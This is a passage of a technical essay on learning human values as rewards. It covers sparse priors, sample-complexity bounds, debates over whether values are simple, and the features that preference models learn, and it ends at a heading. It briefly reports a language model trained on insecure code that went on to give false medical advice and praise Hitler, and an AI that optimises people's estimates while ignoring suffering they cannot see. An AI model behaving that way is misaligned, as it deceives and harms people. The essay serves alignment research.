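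Q Home also compares the principle with a trick for cheating at video games. To find the number that stores their remaining lives, a player lists every number in the program's memory, loses a life, and discards the numbers that didn't fall. The player then gains a life and discards those that didn't rise. After a few rounds only a handful remain, usually including the real count and the copy shown on the screen. A learner might similarly discard every variable whose behaviour doesn't follow simple rules.

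This principle would help a lot with raw data, because few if any of the 2,289 numbers in the robot's record of a trip mean much to a person individually. But a child can understand all eight features on the shorter list, including the four that the owner doesn't care about. The principle rules out features that couldn't matter to people, but it gives no reason to think that only half of the remaining ones do.

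In the comments, Davidmanheim objects that people value many things without understanding them. For millennia people chose food they liked and gradually improved their cooking without knowing anything about the chemistry of food or of their own brains. But being able to judge the options they can try tells people little about the options they can't. Davidmanheim expects naive guesses about people's values to fail more the further they get from familiar cases.

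Q Home replies that three desires are involved. A person can care about how food tastes, about particular chemicals that produce particular tastes, or about keeping the present link between chemicals and tastes. Only the desire for particular chemicals needs any chemistry. Q Home adds that the brain machinery behind such judgements could itself count as part of people's ability to comprehend. Davidmanheim disagrees, arguing that people simply run this machinery and make up explanations afterwards.

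Davidmanheim's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. If a judgement counts as comprehension whenever somebody's brain can produce it, then people comprehend everything they have feelings about, and the principle excludes little. Q Home concedes in an appendix that judgements such as "this song is beautiful" depend on "inscrutable brain machinery" and contradict the idea that a few simple properties capture what is easy to comprehend. Q Home argues that an AI doesn't need to know what makes a song good to avoid killing people or tampering with their brains. That may be right, but it supports the more modest project of using the principle to limit side effects.

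Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objects that the post relies on a single scale of complexity shared by humans and machines, but something simple in a machine's internal language may be complicated in ours. How easy something is to optimise also depends on technology. Pink paint is easy to get because a whole industry makes it, and an agent starting from nothing might learn to manipulate people before it could rebuild the supply chain. Q Home answers that there are several slightly different scales and that any of them would work, since one can start from whatever is plainly easy for humans and gradually relax that standard. This is plausible for everyday objects, but much less so for an AI that thinks in concepts no human has.

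The principle also has to allow for variables that are hard to comprehend but matter because of ones that are easy to comprehend. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, and nobody in the Stone Age could have comprehended it as a gas, but it kills people. Q Home's wording allows for this, since something hard to grasp can matter if it connects to something simpler. A learner that deleted the hard variables would lose the carbon monoxide reading.

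### Ten dimensions or a thousand

Another argument for simplicity is that values must be simple to be learnable. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, claims that evolution routed human motivation through a few narrow channels, so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour locally. The post argues that learning values from observation would take an unreasonable amount of data if a thousand independent quantities drove behaviour, but might be feasible if those quantities were first projected onto about ten dimensions.

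The numbers come from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early and influential paper on learning from an expert's behaviour. Their learner tries to match the expert's total for each of $k$ features over time, with later steps counting for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. To come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's total reward with probability at least $1-\delta$, they prove that it suffices to observe

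$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. With the post's choices of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives:

| Horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps ($\gamma = 0.99$) | 120 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples. It also concludes that having ten dimensions instead of a thousand cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 177.

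The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because Abbeel and Ng proved only that this many demonstrations are enough. Far fewer might also be enough. In their test on a grid with 64 features and a horizon of about 100 steps, the formula with the post's settings gives a billion demonstrations, but their learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few. In a driving simulator, it learned to imitate each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration.

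The post also describes $\epsilon = 0.1$ as a 10% tolerance, but $\epsilon$ applies to the total reward, which can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$. At the longer horizon that maximum is 100, so the tolerance is only 0.1%. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the requirement falls to 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for a thousand, regardless of horizon.

Most of the remaining gap comes from one step in the proof. Abbeel and Ng assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most one. So if a learner matches the expert's total for each feature to within $\epsilon$, its reward is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, no matter how many features there are. Their algorithm has a stricter target, a small overall distance between the two lists of totals, which introduces the factor $k$ at the front of the formula. A learner that aimed only to match each feature could avoid that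 factor, and would need about 1,200 demonstrations for ten features and 2,100 for a thousand.

A thousand features may still require much more data than a few, because matching an expert in a familiar setting is easier than finding out what the expert wants. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the true reward, and a robot that has to act in a new room needs more than imitation. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that the data needed to infer a reward function grows at least in proportion to $n\log n$ in problems with $n$ states. If every state has its own feature, more features therefore require more data. So the post is right about the direction, which is the only part its author claims to be confident about, but a growth rate doesn't justify a figure like 20 billion.

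Low dimension also doesn't imply few relevant features. A projection onto ten dimensions can give all thousand original features nonzero weights. A prior that pulled most of those weights to zero would then be wrong, even if the post was right about people. And the ten-feature column of the table applies only to a learner that already knows which ten features matter. In their grid test, Abbeel and Ng found that the learner needed fewer demonstrations when they told it in advance which features had nonzero weights. Methods that have to find the relevant features themselves need some extra data to do so.

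The post suggests a way to check its claim. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of a person's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that. The post also cites research on language models in which four components of the network's activity reproduced nearly all of the effect of training on human preferences.

### One direction is not a short description

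A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* offers more evidence that few features matter. A language model trained to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. Often a single direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a pattern of activity that researchers can turn up or down, controls all of this behavior. The commenter suggests that if one direction controls so much, the model's understanding of morality must occupy a very small space.

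Another commenter disagrees. A network probably also has one direction for "elephant", but you couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The direction works only because the rest of the network already encodes what elephants are. Similarly, a goodness direction ranks the model's representations on a scale the model has already learned, so the existence of that direction doesn't show how much information it took to learn the scale.

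The first commenter admits to having been "a bit glib" and now argues only for an upper limit. A model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes and contains a passable idea of goodness along with everything else it knows, so the idea can't take up more than that. This is true, but 8 gigabytes is 64 billion bits, so the description could still be short or very long. The commenter also guesses that fewer than ten directions would account for most of the variation in how people rank actions. That may well be right, and it would support a low dimension, but it wouldn't answer the elephant objection.

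A similar confusion arises in a question about *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, which summarises the argument that the genome is small, so the innate part of what generates human values can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of items like a crude face detector. The questioner wonders whether this contradicts the view that values are complex. Both can be true, because what a brain ends up valuing depends on its experience as well as its inborn rewards, as the bottleneck post's critic also points out, and a lifetime of experience contains far more information than a genome.

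A short generator could still help a learner if it shows how some values lead to others. De Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, addresses the problem that people care about much more than their actions can ever demonstrate, so an AI has to predict the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx proposes that values have a generative structure, which lets a system infer some of them from others. If the owner wants the laptop dry because she works on it, she probably also wants her notes dry.

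### Complex values and fragile values

The best-known argument that human values are not simple comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. It has two parts, which LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines separately. The *complexity of value* thesis is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that produces them would be long. The *fragility of value* thesis is that losing even a small piece of our values could lead to an outcome most people would find unacceptable.

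The complexity of human values contradicts only the claim that values have a short description. Program length doesn't depend wildly on the choice of language, as a count of features does, because switching languages adds at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. But that amount can be large. A very short message may be enough to point to "elephant" or "kindness" if the system receiving it has already learned what people mean by those words.

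That is one reason to hope that language models can help. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) goes further and argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people learn largely through language and then connect to behaviour. If so, important features should usually have names. The essay describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. It is also hard to reconcile with Davidmanheim's example of food, which people judged long before they had words for what made one food better than another.

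Yudkowsky's example of fragility is boredom. A mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value everything people do except there being someone to have the experiences. It would go on making real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

One answer is that any capable agent would become bored without being told to, because repetition is usually a poor way to reach a goal. But this explains only boredom that serves some other goal. Once the mind has found its best experience, exploring further is useless, and only a dislike of repetition for its own sake would stop the mind from replaying it.

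Value can be fragile even if only a few features matter. An example from LessWrong is a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to your friend. The number has only ten parts and takes about 33 bits to write down, but it is fragile because of the way those parts combine.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a platform for ranking posts, the loss from leaving out a feature depends heavily on how the features combine. True utility was the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being, and leaving out well-being reduced it from 20 to 17.3. Suppose instead that true utility is four times the fourth root of the features' product. The best state is still (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20, but leaving out well-being now reduces it to zero. Including diversity and well-being at half their proper weight still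 gives 17.9. Omitting a feature is then far worse than giving it a moderately wrong weight, which strengthens the case for keeping doubtful features on the list at a low weight.

We don't know which of the two formulas better describes how people value things. Boredom and consciousness look more like factors in a product, while the fork on the table looks like a small term in a sum. Most reward learning uses a weighted sum, which can't represent the product unless someone adds the product as a feature.

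### Values that refer to hidden things

*The Pointers Problem*, by AI safety researcher John Wentworth, describes a difficulty that remains even if only one feature matters and everyone can name it. An AI tries to learn a person's values by showing him pictures from different possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. He can't examine an entire world, so he probably won't notice the genocide and will rank that world equal to a similar one without it, though he would much prefer the second. He would notice only if the AI already considered the difference important enough to point out.

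The person knows that genocide matters and would say so if asked, but his rankings don't reveal it. So the AI needs a relevance prior before it can ask a useful question.

Wentworth's explanation is that human values are a function of *latent variables*, which are quantities in a person's own model of the world that the person infers from what they see but never observes directly. *The pointers problem distilled* gives the examples of someone else's inner experience of happiness and of beings we don't know exist. An AI that learns only from people's rankings will optimise people's estimates of these variables, so it will treat suffering that nobody can see as if it didn't exist. The strangers in Lewis's swapped worlds are in the same position, since behaviour alone can't show whether anybody cares about them.

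Q Home hopes that the comprehension principle will solve this too. A simple model that treats a diamond as a basic object would automatically match it to a cloud of atoms in a more complex model, and we could then use the match to identify which plans preserve the diamond. TsviBT replies in the comments that designing a language in which an AI is both safe and useful is almost a restatement of the whole problem. Q Home more or less agrees, but maintains that the principle gives some definite guidance on what the language should look like. The objection stands until someone writes down the matching procedure. A hidden variable may also have no match, as when someone wants to avoid angering a ghost.

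Reward learning usually defines a feature as a property that the system can measure, which obscures the problem that people may care about properties it can't measure. The coffee robot can measure its distance from an infant, but the owner cares about whether the infant gets hurt, which no sensor measures. If the robot treats distance as what matters, it assigns no penalty to splashing coffee onto the child as long as the mug stays two metres away.

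## Sparse priors on reward weights

A designer who doesn't know which features on the robot's list its owner cares about can still use a *sparse prior*, which assigns high probability to most reward weights being zero or nearly zero. "Sparse" has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. There, a *sparse reward* is one the system rarely receives. A robot that earns a point only when the mug reaches the desk has a sparse reward, even if success depends on a hundred features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the word this way, for robot data that label each attempt only as a success or a failure. A reward that scores every moment of the trip by the mug's distance from the laptop is not sparse in this sense, but its weights are sparse because it depends on only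 one feature.

Sparsity can also apply to how often rewards change over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume that what an agent wants changes rarely, and find the sequence of rewards with the fewest changes that explains its behaviour. In a simulated grid world with five changes over 50 steps, the method found all five when it had the agent's exact policy. It found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 recorded trajectories and needed eight million to find all five, but it never found more than five.

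A second method in the same paper does concern features. It searches for the smallest set of features that could account for the rewards at every step, without starting from a list. In a small test, it recovered the two features behind the simulated rewards, one for a home square and one for a water square, but only after Shehab and colleagues aligned its answer with the true features. They had to do this because infinitely many other pairs fitted equally well.

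### Laplace, spike-and-slab and horseshoe

The *Laplace prior* has a sharp peak at zero:

$$p(w_i) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\, e^{-\lambda |w_i|}$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the peak sharper. To find the single most probable set of weights, take the logarithm of Bayes' rule and minimise

$$-\log P(D \mid w) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The second term is the *L1 penalty*, and statisticians call the resulting method the lasso. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017) explains that many penalties correspond to a prior in this way. For example, a penalty on squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior. The L1 penalty rises by the same amount for every extra unit of weight, so it moves large and small weights towards zero by the same distance. A small weight that reaches zero stays there.

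The *spike-and-slab prior* states the probability of relevance outright:

$$p(w_i) = (1-\pi)\,\delta_0(w_i) + \pi\, N(w_i;\, 0, c^2)$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the spike, which puts all its probability on zero, and the slab is a Gaussian with standard deviation $c$. The number $\pi$ is the relevance prior. According to *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (Skinner, Guo and Li, 2026), analysts typically give every feature the same $\pi$, but a language model can supply a different one for each.

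The *horseshoe prior* imitates this with a smooth curve:

$$w_i \sim N(0,\, \tau^2 h_i^2), \qquad h_i \sim C^+(0,1)$$

$C^+$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, which mostly produces modest positive numbers but occasionally very large ones. A small $\tau$ pulls every weight towards zero, and a large $h_i$ lets an individual weight stay far from it. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) describes the horseshoe as a standard benchmark. Its main advantage is computational, since it avoids having to consider separate combinations of relevant features. With a thousand features, spike-and-slab has about $10^{301}$ of them.

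To compare the priors, suppose the weights estimated from the data alone are −5 for the laptop and −0.3 for the fork, each with a standard error of 0.5.

| Prior | The laptop's −5 becomes | The fork's −0.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | −4.0 | −0.24 |
| Laplace, $\lambda = 2$ | −4.5 | 0 |
| Spike-and-slab, $\pi = 0.01$, $c = 5$ | −4.95 | −0.0004 |
| Horseshoe, small $\tau$ | about −4.9 | close to 0 |

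The Laplace row gives the most probable weight, and the other rows give the posterior mean. The Laplace prior sets the fork's weight to zero but also underestimates the laptop's weight, which the spike-and-slab and horseshoe priors barely change.

Only the spike-and-slab prior assigns a probability to the hypothesis that a feature doesn't matter. The Laplace prior, like the uniform prior, gives no probability to a weight of exactly zero, so zeros appear only in the single most probable set of weights. Bhadra and colleagues report a proof that the full Laplace posterior converges to the true weights more slowly than its peak does. The L1 penalty can therefore give a good single estimate of the weights, but the corresponding Laplace posterior is a poor guide to how confident the robot should be.

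### Why sparsity saves comparisons

The clearest results on preferences come from Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. They assume that people choose between pairs of options by the Bradley-Terry formula or something similar, and that at most $k$ of the $d$ candidate features have nonzero weights. They measure error by how far the learned reward gap between two options is from the true gap, squared and averaged over the $n$ pairs compared. For the best possible method, the error shrinks in proportion to

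$$\frac{d}{n} \ \text{ without the assumption, and } \ \frac{k\log(d/k)}{n} \ \text{ with it.}$$

If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 46. Up to constants, a learner that assumes sparsity therefore needs about 46 comparisons, while one that doesn't needs 1,000.

The logarithm comes from having to find which features matter. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten features from a thousand, and the natural logarithm of that number is 54. Doubling the list to 2,000 candidates raises the formula's value only from 46 to 53, and a list of a million raises it to 115. This makes the advice to err on the side of extra features much easier to follow. But if 500 of the thousand features matter, the formula gives 347, and the reduction is less than threefold.

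Forty-six comparisons wouldn't really be enough. In the example that Yao and colleagues use to illustrate their constants, a learner that set every weight to zero without seeing any data would have an error of at most 1. Their formula guarantees an error below 1, with 95% confidence, only after about 63,000 comparisons. Guarantees of this kind are usually very loose, so the formula is more useful for estimating how the number of comparisons needed grows than for estimating the number itself.

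A simulation by Skinner and colleagues illustrates the gap. Twenty of 1,000 features mattered, all with a weight of one, and every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives 78 for this case. Ordinary spike-and-slab did badly with 100 observations, even though each observation was a number, which is more informative than a choice. It scored 0.325 out of 1 for finding the right features, and its errors in the weights added up to 29.8, compared with 20 for setting every weight to zero.

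The best possible method is impractical because it has to fit every set of ten features separately. The L1 penalty avoids this search. Yao and colleagues prove that the error with an L1 penalty shrinks like $k\log d/n$ if the data satisfy a condition on how the features vary. Without that condition, they guarantee only $\sqrt{k \log d/n}$. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 690 comparisons with the condition and 6,900 without it, compared with 10,000 for a learner that doesn't assume sparsity.

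The condition excludes the features that are hardest to learn. Among other things, it requires the average squared difference between the two options to be at least one half on every feature. If an infant is at stake in one comparison in a thousand, and the options then differ by one unit on that feature, its average is only 0.001. With a thousand features, the condition also implies that the two options in a pair are typically at least 22 units apart. The theorem's constants grow very quickly with that distance, so the faster guarantee is weaker than it looks for long lists of features.

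Errors on a rare feature also barely change the error measure, which is like the one in the bound from Zhu and colleagues. If the infant's true weight is −5 and the learner sets it to zero, the average squared error rises by 25/1,000, or 0.025. Misjudging the fork's weight by 0.2 adds 0.04 if the options always differ by one unit on that feature, so a robot that ignores infants can score as more accurate than one that slightly overrates forks.

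### Experiments with irrelevant features

Earlier experiments in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed the benefit of sparsity in practice. Simulated users chose between mushrooms described by six features, such as colour and smell, and their reward depended on one, three or all six of them. Some learners saw only the choices. Others also saw which mushroom the user preferred on each feature, which features had mattered to the choice, or both. The learner that saw both needed the fewest examples, and its lead was largest when few features mattered.

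How the learner uses this information explains much of the pattern. If the user mentions only colour, the learner swaps the other features between the two mushrooms and assumes that the choice would stay the same. Five irrelevant features yield up to 31 extra comparisons, three yield up to seven, and zero yield none. Because the user says which features matter, the learner needs less data even without a sparse prior.

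Peng and colleagues also considered letting the unmentioned features take any value, but chose the more cautious method of swapping only the values in the pair. The difference could be serious for rare features. Suppose the coffee robot's owner compares two trips with no infant nearby and mentions only the laptop. The less cautious method would generate imaginary trips past an infant and record that she doesn't mind them.

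Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, tested much longer lists, with up to 95% of the inputs pure noise. Their method, R2N, starts by cutting 80% of the connections between the inputs and the first layer of the reward network. During training, it repeatedly drops the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where they would improve the fit fastest. In one task with 90% noise, only 17 of a simulated running robot's 171 inputs were real. R2N learned significantly faster than training with an L1 penalty in four out of five tasks.

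Part of that lead may come from R2N also pruning the networks that control the robot, since the L1 penalty applied only to the reward network. R2N did significantly worse when it pruned only the reward network. The noise was also fairly easy to ignore, because in most runs it consisted of independent random numbers. When Muslimani and colleagues gave the noise features the same distributions as real ones, performance fell, though R2N still beat the unmodified method. Even these noise features were unrelated to reward, whereas the distractors in Tien and colleagues' robot-arm task misled the learner because they varied with reward.

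The gains are smaller at the coffee robot's scale. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues tried a prior that only pulled the weights of presumed distractors towards zero. In simulation, it did better than a uniform prior but worse than their full method, which beat the uniform prior by 13% after five questions. They suggest that much of the full method's gain came from discarding misleading evidence about features the teacher had neglected, which a sparse prior doesn't do.

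### How long a rare feature can stay hidden

Give a feature a 1% prior probability of relevance, so that the odds are 99 to 1 against it. Suppose each comparison in which it varies multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5. After $m$ such comparisons the odds are

$$\frac{1.5^m}{99}$$

This is 0.87 after eleven comparisons and 1.31 after twelve, so it takes about twelve to bring the feature to even odds. If the feature varies in every comparison, the robot needs twelve answers. If it varies in one comparison in a thousand, like the infant in the robot's path, the robot needs about 12,000. Because infants turn up at random, there is only a 54% chance that 12,000 comparisons will include twelve or more with an infant. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 18,000 comparisons.

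The strictness of the prior matters less than how often the feature comes up. A prior probability of 10% lowers the number of useful comparisons needed from twelve to six, and one of 0.1% raises it to eighteen. If the feature came up ten times as often, the total number of comparisons needed would fall by 90%. So a designer worried about infants gains more from collecting comparisons that involve them than from making the prior more generous.

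Picking the safer of two otherwise equal trips multiplies the odds that an owner cares about infants by 1.5 if she would pick it 75% of the time when she cares and 50% of the time when she doesn't. The factor can't exceed 2 in such a comparison, because an indifferent owner would pick the safer trip half the time, and even with a factor of 2 it still takes seven choices. The factor can be much larger if the trip that avoids the infant is worse in every other way, since an indifferent owner might then pick it only 5% of the time. If an owner who cares would almost always pick it, each such choice multiplies the odds by nearly 20, and two choices are enough.

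The L1 penalty can be far slower. In some of their experiments, Yao and colleagues set its strength to $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ relative to the average fit per comparison. A weight leaves zero only if moving it improves the average fit faster than the penalty rises. Suppose the infant's distance differs by one unit in a fraction $p$ of comparisons, the trips are otherwise equal, and the owner always picks the safer one. The fit then improves at a rate of $p/2$, so the weight stays at exactly zero until

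$$\frac{p}{2} > \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > \frac{1}{p^2}$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand, that is a million comparisons, including a thousand unanimous choices about infants.

*Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2017) shows that priors like the horseshoe in effect treat features that vary more as more relevant, which is why statisticians usually rescale every feature to the same variance. In the example, rescaling lowers the threshold from $1/p^2$ to $1/p$, or about a thousand comparisons. But it amplifies every rare feature equally. A rare kind of fork that appeared twice would get the same boost, and two chance choices could give it a large weight.

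The horseshoe has the opposite weakness, because it hardly restrains large weights. If the owner picks the safer trip every time an infant is involved, a larger weight always fits her choices better, so her choices put no upper limit on the weight. Piironen and Vehtari warn that the posterior mean may then not exist. Their *regularized horseshoe* adds a limit like the width of the slab. A rare but crucial feature will probably need this limit, because the evidence about it will usually be a few unanimous choices.

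It also matters whether the robot keeps a point estimate or the full posterior. A *point estimate* is a single best set of weights, and with an L1 penalty it gives a feature that has never varied a weight of zero. A robot with only this estimate can't distinguish a feature it has no evidence about from one that has been thoroughly tested and found irrelevant. A full spike-and-slab posterior keeps the original 1% for the untested feature, so the robot can still take it into account when it plans. The 1% is lost if the designer then reduces the posterior to a list of features, as Skinner and colleagues do with a common rule that keeps only those with a probability above one half.

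Even using the full posterior may not protect the infant. Under the usual slab, weights of +5 and −5 are equally likely, so the average weight of an untested feature is zero, and a robot that acts on average weights will ignore it. The designer also has to specify which sign is more likely. With a slab centred on −500, a 1% chance of relevance gives an average weight of −5, as strong as the laptop's.

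### Features that vary together

The weight pairs (4, 0), (0, 4) and (104, −100) fitted the three Tuesday demonstrations equally well. A sparse prior strongly disfavors (104, −100), because its L1 penalty is $204\lambda$, compared with $4\lambda$ for the other two. But (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all get the same penalty, because their absolute values add up to 4. Small chance variations in the data then determine which feature gets the weight, which is why Bhadra and colleagues call the lasso unstable when features are correlated.

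The *elastic net* is a compromise that adds a penalty on squared weights. The squares sum to 16 for (4, 0) and to 8 for (2, 2), so this penalty favours splitting the weight. For the coffee robot, splitting is probably the better mistake. The robot will avoid a few apples for no reason, but it will keep half the proper weight on the laptop instead of risking putting none there.

A spike-and-slab prior represents this uncertainty more accurately. If two features always vary together and one of them clearly explains the choices, each gets a probability of about one half of mattering. With three such features, each gets about a third. A rule that keeps only features above one half would then discard all three, even though the robot is nearly certain that at least one of them matters.

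If two features always occur together, a prior that treats them alike cannot identify which one people care about. That requires either knowledge about the particular features or comparisons that separate them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) limits its questions to pairs of options that differ in at most two features, so that each answer bears on only one or two weights. This works if the designer controls the options, as in a simulation, but it is harder with recorded behaviour, where a laptop and an apple, for example, may always have appeared together.

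### Features that matter only in combination

The owner may mind the mug passing an infant only when the coffee is hot, and a weighted sum can capture this only if the list includes products of features. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include every square and every product of two, which turns $d$ features into

$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2}$$

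Adding every square and pairwise product expands eight features to 44 and a thousand to 501,500. In the larger case, with ten relevant entries, $k\log(d/k)$ rises only from 46 to 108, so learning weights for a list this long is conceivable with a sparse prior, though it would be hopeless with a uniform one.

Their experiments suggest that the products are useful but need pruning. In a task where a cart balances a pole, a policy trained on the true reward scored 500. Policies trained on learned rewards scored 8 with the original features alone, 115 with the whole enlarged list and 455 with a selection from it. But in two other tasks, the whole list did about as well as the selection.

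The selection method scores each candidate feature separately by how well it predicts a trajectory's probability in the expert's data. Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, acknowledge that such scores don't account for interactions, which they leave to the later step that fits the weights. That step can't recover a feature that the selection method has dropped. Suppose the owner wants the mug's handle on the left for left-handed guests and on the right for everyone else. If half the guests are left-handed, neither the handle's position nor the guest's handedness predicts the owner's approval by itself. A method that screens the original features one by one would drop both before forming their product.

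Combinations are also rarer than their parts. If an infant is at stake in one comparison in a thousand and the coffee is hot half the time, the product varies in one comparison in two thousand. The earlier calculation then gives 24,000 comparisons instead of 12,000. If the designer also gives products a lower prior probability, say 0.01%, the number of useful comparisons needed rises from 12 to 23, and the total rises to 46,000.

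### Evidence from real preferences

Most of this work assumes sparsity without testing it. Peng and colleagues cite a belief that real rewards depend on few features. They gave the 36 participants in their study reward functions to apply, so the results show that people can report which features matter in a given function, not how many features matter to them. The 12 participants in the study by Merker and colleagues also worked from four stated objectives. Muslimani and colleagues used a simulated teacher and left human subjects to future work.

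Success with compact rewards in simulators is weak evidence too. Baimukashev and colleagues matched or came fairly close to expert behaviour on several simulated robots with rewards of 10 to 20 parameters, where rival methods used 609. But engineers had written the true rewards for those robots as short formulas.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) constructs a small collection of language models meant to include a good one for every user. One version assumes that each user cares about only a few of the available scores, and its guarantee weakens for users who also care about the others.

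The best evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who used two datasets of real human choices between pieces of text. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a final layer of 2,048 weights on its internal features. An L1 penalty improved prediction accuracy by at least 3% over no penalty. With 800 comparisons, the penalty left about 4.5% of the weights nonzero on one dataset and 4.2% on the other, or roughly 90 features each.

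This shows that a sparse prior can help predict real choices from limited data, but not that people care about 90 things. With 3,200 comparisons, the share of nonzero weights rose to about 7.5% and 7.2%, or roughly 150 features. The penalty was half as strong at that size, which may explain the increase, but the count shows no sign of leveling off. The features are also unnamed directions inside a network, and choosing different directions would give a different count. The sparse prior was tested only against no penalty, so a prior that shrank every weight without setting any to zero might have helped as much.

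Statisticians sometimes defend sparse methods by arguing that no method does uniformly well when many features matter, so one may as well use a method that succeeds when few do. Bhadra and colleagues point to a method called LAVA that weakens this argument. LAVA represents the weights as a few large ones plus many small ones, and it does about as well as the lasso when few features matter and about as well as a Gaussian prior when many do. This mixture plausibly describes human preferences, and the existing experiments can't rule it out.

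The small weights may hardly affect predictions, but they matter a good deal once a powerful system optimises the learned reward. Setting a feature's weight to zero then has the same effect as omitting the feature, and on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's platform, omitting features did far more harm than halving their weights. A designer who uses an L1 penalty to learn what people want should therefore be wary of optimising the sparse reward directly, and may do better to restore small weights to plausible features first.

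## Which features preference models pick up from human comparisons

Chatbot developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a preference model on them, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. They seldom write out a feature list or choose an explicit sparse prior. Training determines which features matter, and nobody has to name them.

### How training selects features

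For one comparison, let $d_i$ be the amount of feature $i$ in the chosen answer minus the amount in the rejected one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the choice the person made. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each training step changes the feature's weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(1-p)\,d_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If every weight starts at zero, $p$ is one half for every pair, so the first steps move each weight in proportion to the average difference between chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answers have more bullet points, the weight on bullet points rises. It rises whether people wanted bullet points or wanted the clear thinking that tended to come with them.

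As training continues, $p$ approaches one for the pairs that the model already predicts well, and those pairs then hardly change the weights. A feature that predicts choices early in training therefore leaves less for other features to explain.

A real preference model is a neural network whose features also change during training, so its weights aren't labeled. Researchers can examine the human comparisons it was trained on to find out which features it has probably picked up.

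### Finding the features in a dataset

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds these features without anyone guessing them in advance. It first turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The resulting list represents how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret it.

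A *sparse autoencoder* makes the difference between two answers readable. It is a small neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It compresses the 1,536 numbers representing the difference to 32, of which only about four may be nonzero for a typical pair, and rebuilds the original numbers from those four. With so few numbers, the network rebuilds most accurately if each one stands for a difference that keeps recurring, such as one answer using emojis and the other not. The number's sign shows which answer has more of that feature.

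Next, a language model reads five pairs in which one of the 32 numbers is large and describes how the answers differ. A second language model uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these labels correlate significantly with the autoencoder's numbers.

The last step is a regression that predicts the choice from each feature $z_j$, while controlling for the difference in length $\ell$:

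$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If $\beta_j$ is positive, people tended to choose the answer with more of the feature.

The autoencoder, which isn't given people's choices, finds what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*. These are the features that differ between the paired answers, so the data could reveal a preference about them. The regression finds *expressed preferences*, the features that predict what people chose. If a feature varies but has no effect in the regression, people had the chance to favour it and on average didn't. A preference model that starts from zero gives it a weight of about zero, and does the same for a feature that never varies, which people had no chance to favour.

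The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show how much the measurable preferences depend on where the responses come from. Contributors to both received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model told to write four responses with diverse values, and they differ much more in content.

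### How much a few features explain

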